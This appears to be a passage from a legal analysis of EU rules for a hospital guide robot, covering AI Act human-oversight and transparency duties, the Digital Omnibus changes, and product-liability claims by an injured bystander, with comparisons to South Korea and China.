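Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists what those people must be able to do. In the hospital, the guard would need to understand what the guide can and cannot do and notice when it behaves oddly. She would have to interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing that "visitor lost, 70%" is an estimate. She would also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much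 on a machine's output, which is a real risk for someone who has seen the guide make correct decisions all morning. She must be free to disregard or reverse its decision, and able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These are overrides for the overseer. The visitor can benefit from them only if the guard is paying attention.

The article applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use, and the article now applies from a different date in each case.

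### The product route

An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the product is of a kind that an independent body must assess. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a safety component that uses vision to detect a person in a robot's work area and trigger a safe stop. The guide's braking program does much the same, so it meets the first condition.

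The language model is harder to classify because its legal status depends on the layers beneath it. Helping visitors is not a safety function, but a system also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people. A bad decision about whom to approach causes only annoyance if the braking program works whatever the language model does, but the model's failure is dangerous if the model can switch off the brakes or send the guide down a staircase.

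For machinery, the second condition depends on a list in the Machinery Regulation. The list includes machines with embedded, self-evolving safety functions based on machine learning, and separately sold devices that detect people. If a company builds its own detector and the detector stops learning before the robot is sold, the robot could plausibly stay off the list. Two similar guide robots might then fall into different legal categories because one company bought its detector and the other built its own.

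Even a guide that meets both conditions no longer comes directly under Article 14. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made them law in July 2026. The regulation moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

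The matching requirements must cover human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. The Omnibus list omits Article 26, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under this route, the maker of the guide would have to provide a way to oversee it, but the hospital would not have to put a trained guard at the tablet.

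### The use route

The AI Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. It defines the term as covering systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include data about their faces and behaviour. A guide robot that infers from a visitor's gaze and walk that she wants help may well be inferring an intention.

However, the preamble to the Act gives feelings such as anger, shame and amusement as examples of emotions, and it excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements unless a system uses them to infer emotions. A guide robot that approaches anyone who has stood in front of the directory for 20 seconds therefore probably falls outside the rules on emotion recognition, but one that looks for anxious faces almost certainly does not. The Osaka station robot, whose language model was meant to detect subtle emotions in people's voices,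 would have a similar problem in Europe. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban could apply in the lobby because nurses cross it all day.

If the guide does recognise emotions, Article 14 applies through this route from 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, however, a model already on the market before that date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The guide from March 2027 might therefore need human oversight by 2030 in a public hospital, if the hospital counts as a public authority, but never need it in a private clinic. Replacing the language model could count as a significant change, and the requirements would then apply sooner.

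The guide would also be on the high-risk list if the hospital started using it to sort emergency patients by urgency. A guide that only gives directions and reacts to simple movements is probably not on the list. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of any service robot.

### Duties that do not depend on high risk

The guide must still make clear that it is an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems that Article 50 covers, and explain that an interaction "does not have to be initiated by a human". People must get the information no later than the first interaction. A robot that approaches people may begin an interaction before it speaks, because the guidelines count actions that prompt a human response as interaction. A clear label on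 the guide's front would be safer than relying on its greeting alone.

There is an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the European Commission wants it to be narrow and rules it out where the public includes people who may find the situation less obvious, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. All of these groups visit hospitals, so the exception may not cover a hospital guide, even one with visible wheels and a metal arm. A visitor who sees that the guide is a machine may also still assume that a receptionist is speaking through it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the authorities enforcing the Act are likely to follow them.

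If the guide recognises emotions, the hospital must tell people so. The hospital must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although since the Omnibus it no longer has to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Data protection law also applies to the cameras.

Under the Omnibus, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI that is high-risk because of machinery rules, and Article 50 is not one of them. If an authority treated the guide's language model and braking program as one high-risk system, a literal reading would remove the duty to tell visitors about the AI. Treating them as two systems would keep that duty and is probably closer to what the legislators intended.

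### What an injured bystander must prove

Suppose that in June 2027 the guide rolls towards a woman at the directory. A man standing behind her moves aside, the guide catches one of his crutches, and he falls and breaks his wrist. He had not asked the guide for anything or even noticed it.

The new Product Liability Directive covers him because it protects anyone injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought or used it. It applies because the hospital's guide went on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write the directive into national law by that date. If France were late, the man could not simply rely on the directive against a private company, although French courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will be using both for years.

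He must prove that he was injured, that the guide was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but he does not have to show that the maker was careless. A medical report proves the injury, and the hospital's security footage may show the collision. The collision alone does not prove a defect, since a person can fall against a well-designed robot.

If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

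The court must presume that the guide was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The guide broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If its sensors could not detect thin objects such as crutches, it may have broken the Machinery Regulation's rule on obstacles.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction, for example if the guide had been spinning in circles.
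- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the man shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption is the most useful when nobody can explain a neural network's output. It can also cover the causal link. Separately, the court must presume that link if the guide was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

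Software is now explicitly a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The man could therefore also claim against the supplier of the language model if a defect in the model caused the accident. The maker stays responsible for defects in updates it controls, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so the maker of a robot that acts unasked cannot avoid liability simply by arguing that the robot's behaviour was unexpected. The maker may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

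The case could depend on the record of the guide's safety decisions, but the man may not get it. The Machinery Regulation requires that record only for authorities, while the directive provides for the disclosure of any relevant evidence that the defendant has. A court will have to decide how the two rules apply together. He has three years to bring a claim, counted from when he knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was responsible, but the maker may delete the data after one year. If he sues in the second year, the maker could reply that it has nothing left to disclose.

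His claim would be harder to prove if the guide had never touched him, but had startled him as it approached so that he stepped back and fell. His injury would still count, but he would have to show that the approach was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even though the guide might have moved exactly as its designers intended.

The directive does not make the hospital liable just for using the guide. If staff had ignored a warning about crowded lobbies, he would have to sue the hospital under national law. A separate European proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, including claims against organisations that use it, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The new directive also does not cover financial loss from a missed appointment, invasion of privacy, or discrimination in whom the guide offers to help.

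### Too many rules, or too few

Manufacturers can support their complaint by quoting the Omnibus, in which legislators accept that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps" and that delayed standards have made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without the change, the maker of a guide robot with a high-risk braking program would have had to show under both laws that it had controlled the same risk, which would have been hardest for a small company.

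The overlap was never complete, because the AI Act already allowed companies to include AI risks in their existing safety assessments, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, says that the Omnibus aims to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, and that its real effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. For now, uncertainty seems a bigger burden than duplication, since a company designing a guide robot today cannot know what human oversight it will have to provide in August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers that, until harmonised standards appear, they must assess risks using current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

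The argument from the consumer side is that the laws protect visitors mainly through other people. The guard has the tablet, the operator receives the explanation and the authority receives the safety record. A visitor is entitled to learn that the guide robot uses AI, but none of the three laws gives her a right to stop it, to find out why it chose her or to have it record her refusal. The delay to 2028 also covers years when hospitals may be buying their first guide robots.

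Both complaints have merit, and some changes would help one side without hurting the other. Defining "self-evolving" would reduce manufacturers' need for legal advice and make clear to consumers which robots must stay within set limits. Keeping the safety record for three years instead of one would match the time people have to sue, and would cost little because the record need not contain images. A duty to explain every approach to every visitor would be harder to justify, since a short "You looked lost" from the robot would usually be enough.

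### China and South Korea

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. It requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and transport. A guide robot that only gives directions would probably not qualify, even in a hospital. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, much as under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Since 2018, South Korean law has also presumed that a product that injures someone is defective if it was in normal use, the cause lay within the manufacturer's control and such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect.

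South Korea also has rules specifically for robots. Since late 2023, delivery and patrol robots weighing up to 500 kg have been allowed on pavements at up to 15 km/h if they pass a safety certification, and their operators must carry insurance. These rules cover outdoor robots, so the serving robot in Pocheon did not need that certificate.

China relies more on general liability law, technical standards and local rules. Its Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and lets the injured person claim from the seller instead. The court opinion of September 2026 on obtaining evidence has a similar purpose to Europe's disclosure rule. However, the standards that China's industry ministry proposed for humanoids are due only by 2028. Hangzhou's identification codes would help the man with the broken wrist find out who made and serviced the guide,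 whereas under European law he would depend largely on labels and paperwork.

None of the three European laws requires the maker of the guide to carry insurance, so the man could win his case against a small company that cannot pay him. The Korean insurance rule addresses this problem.
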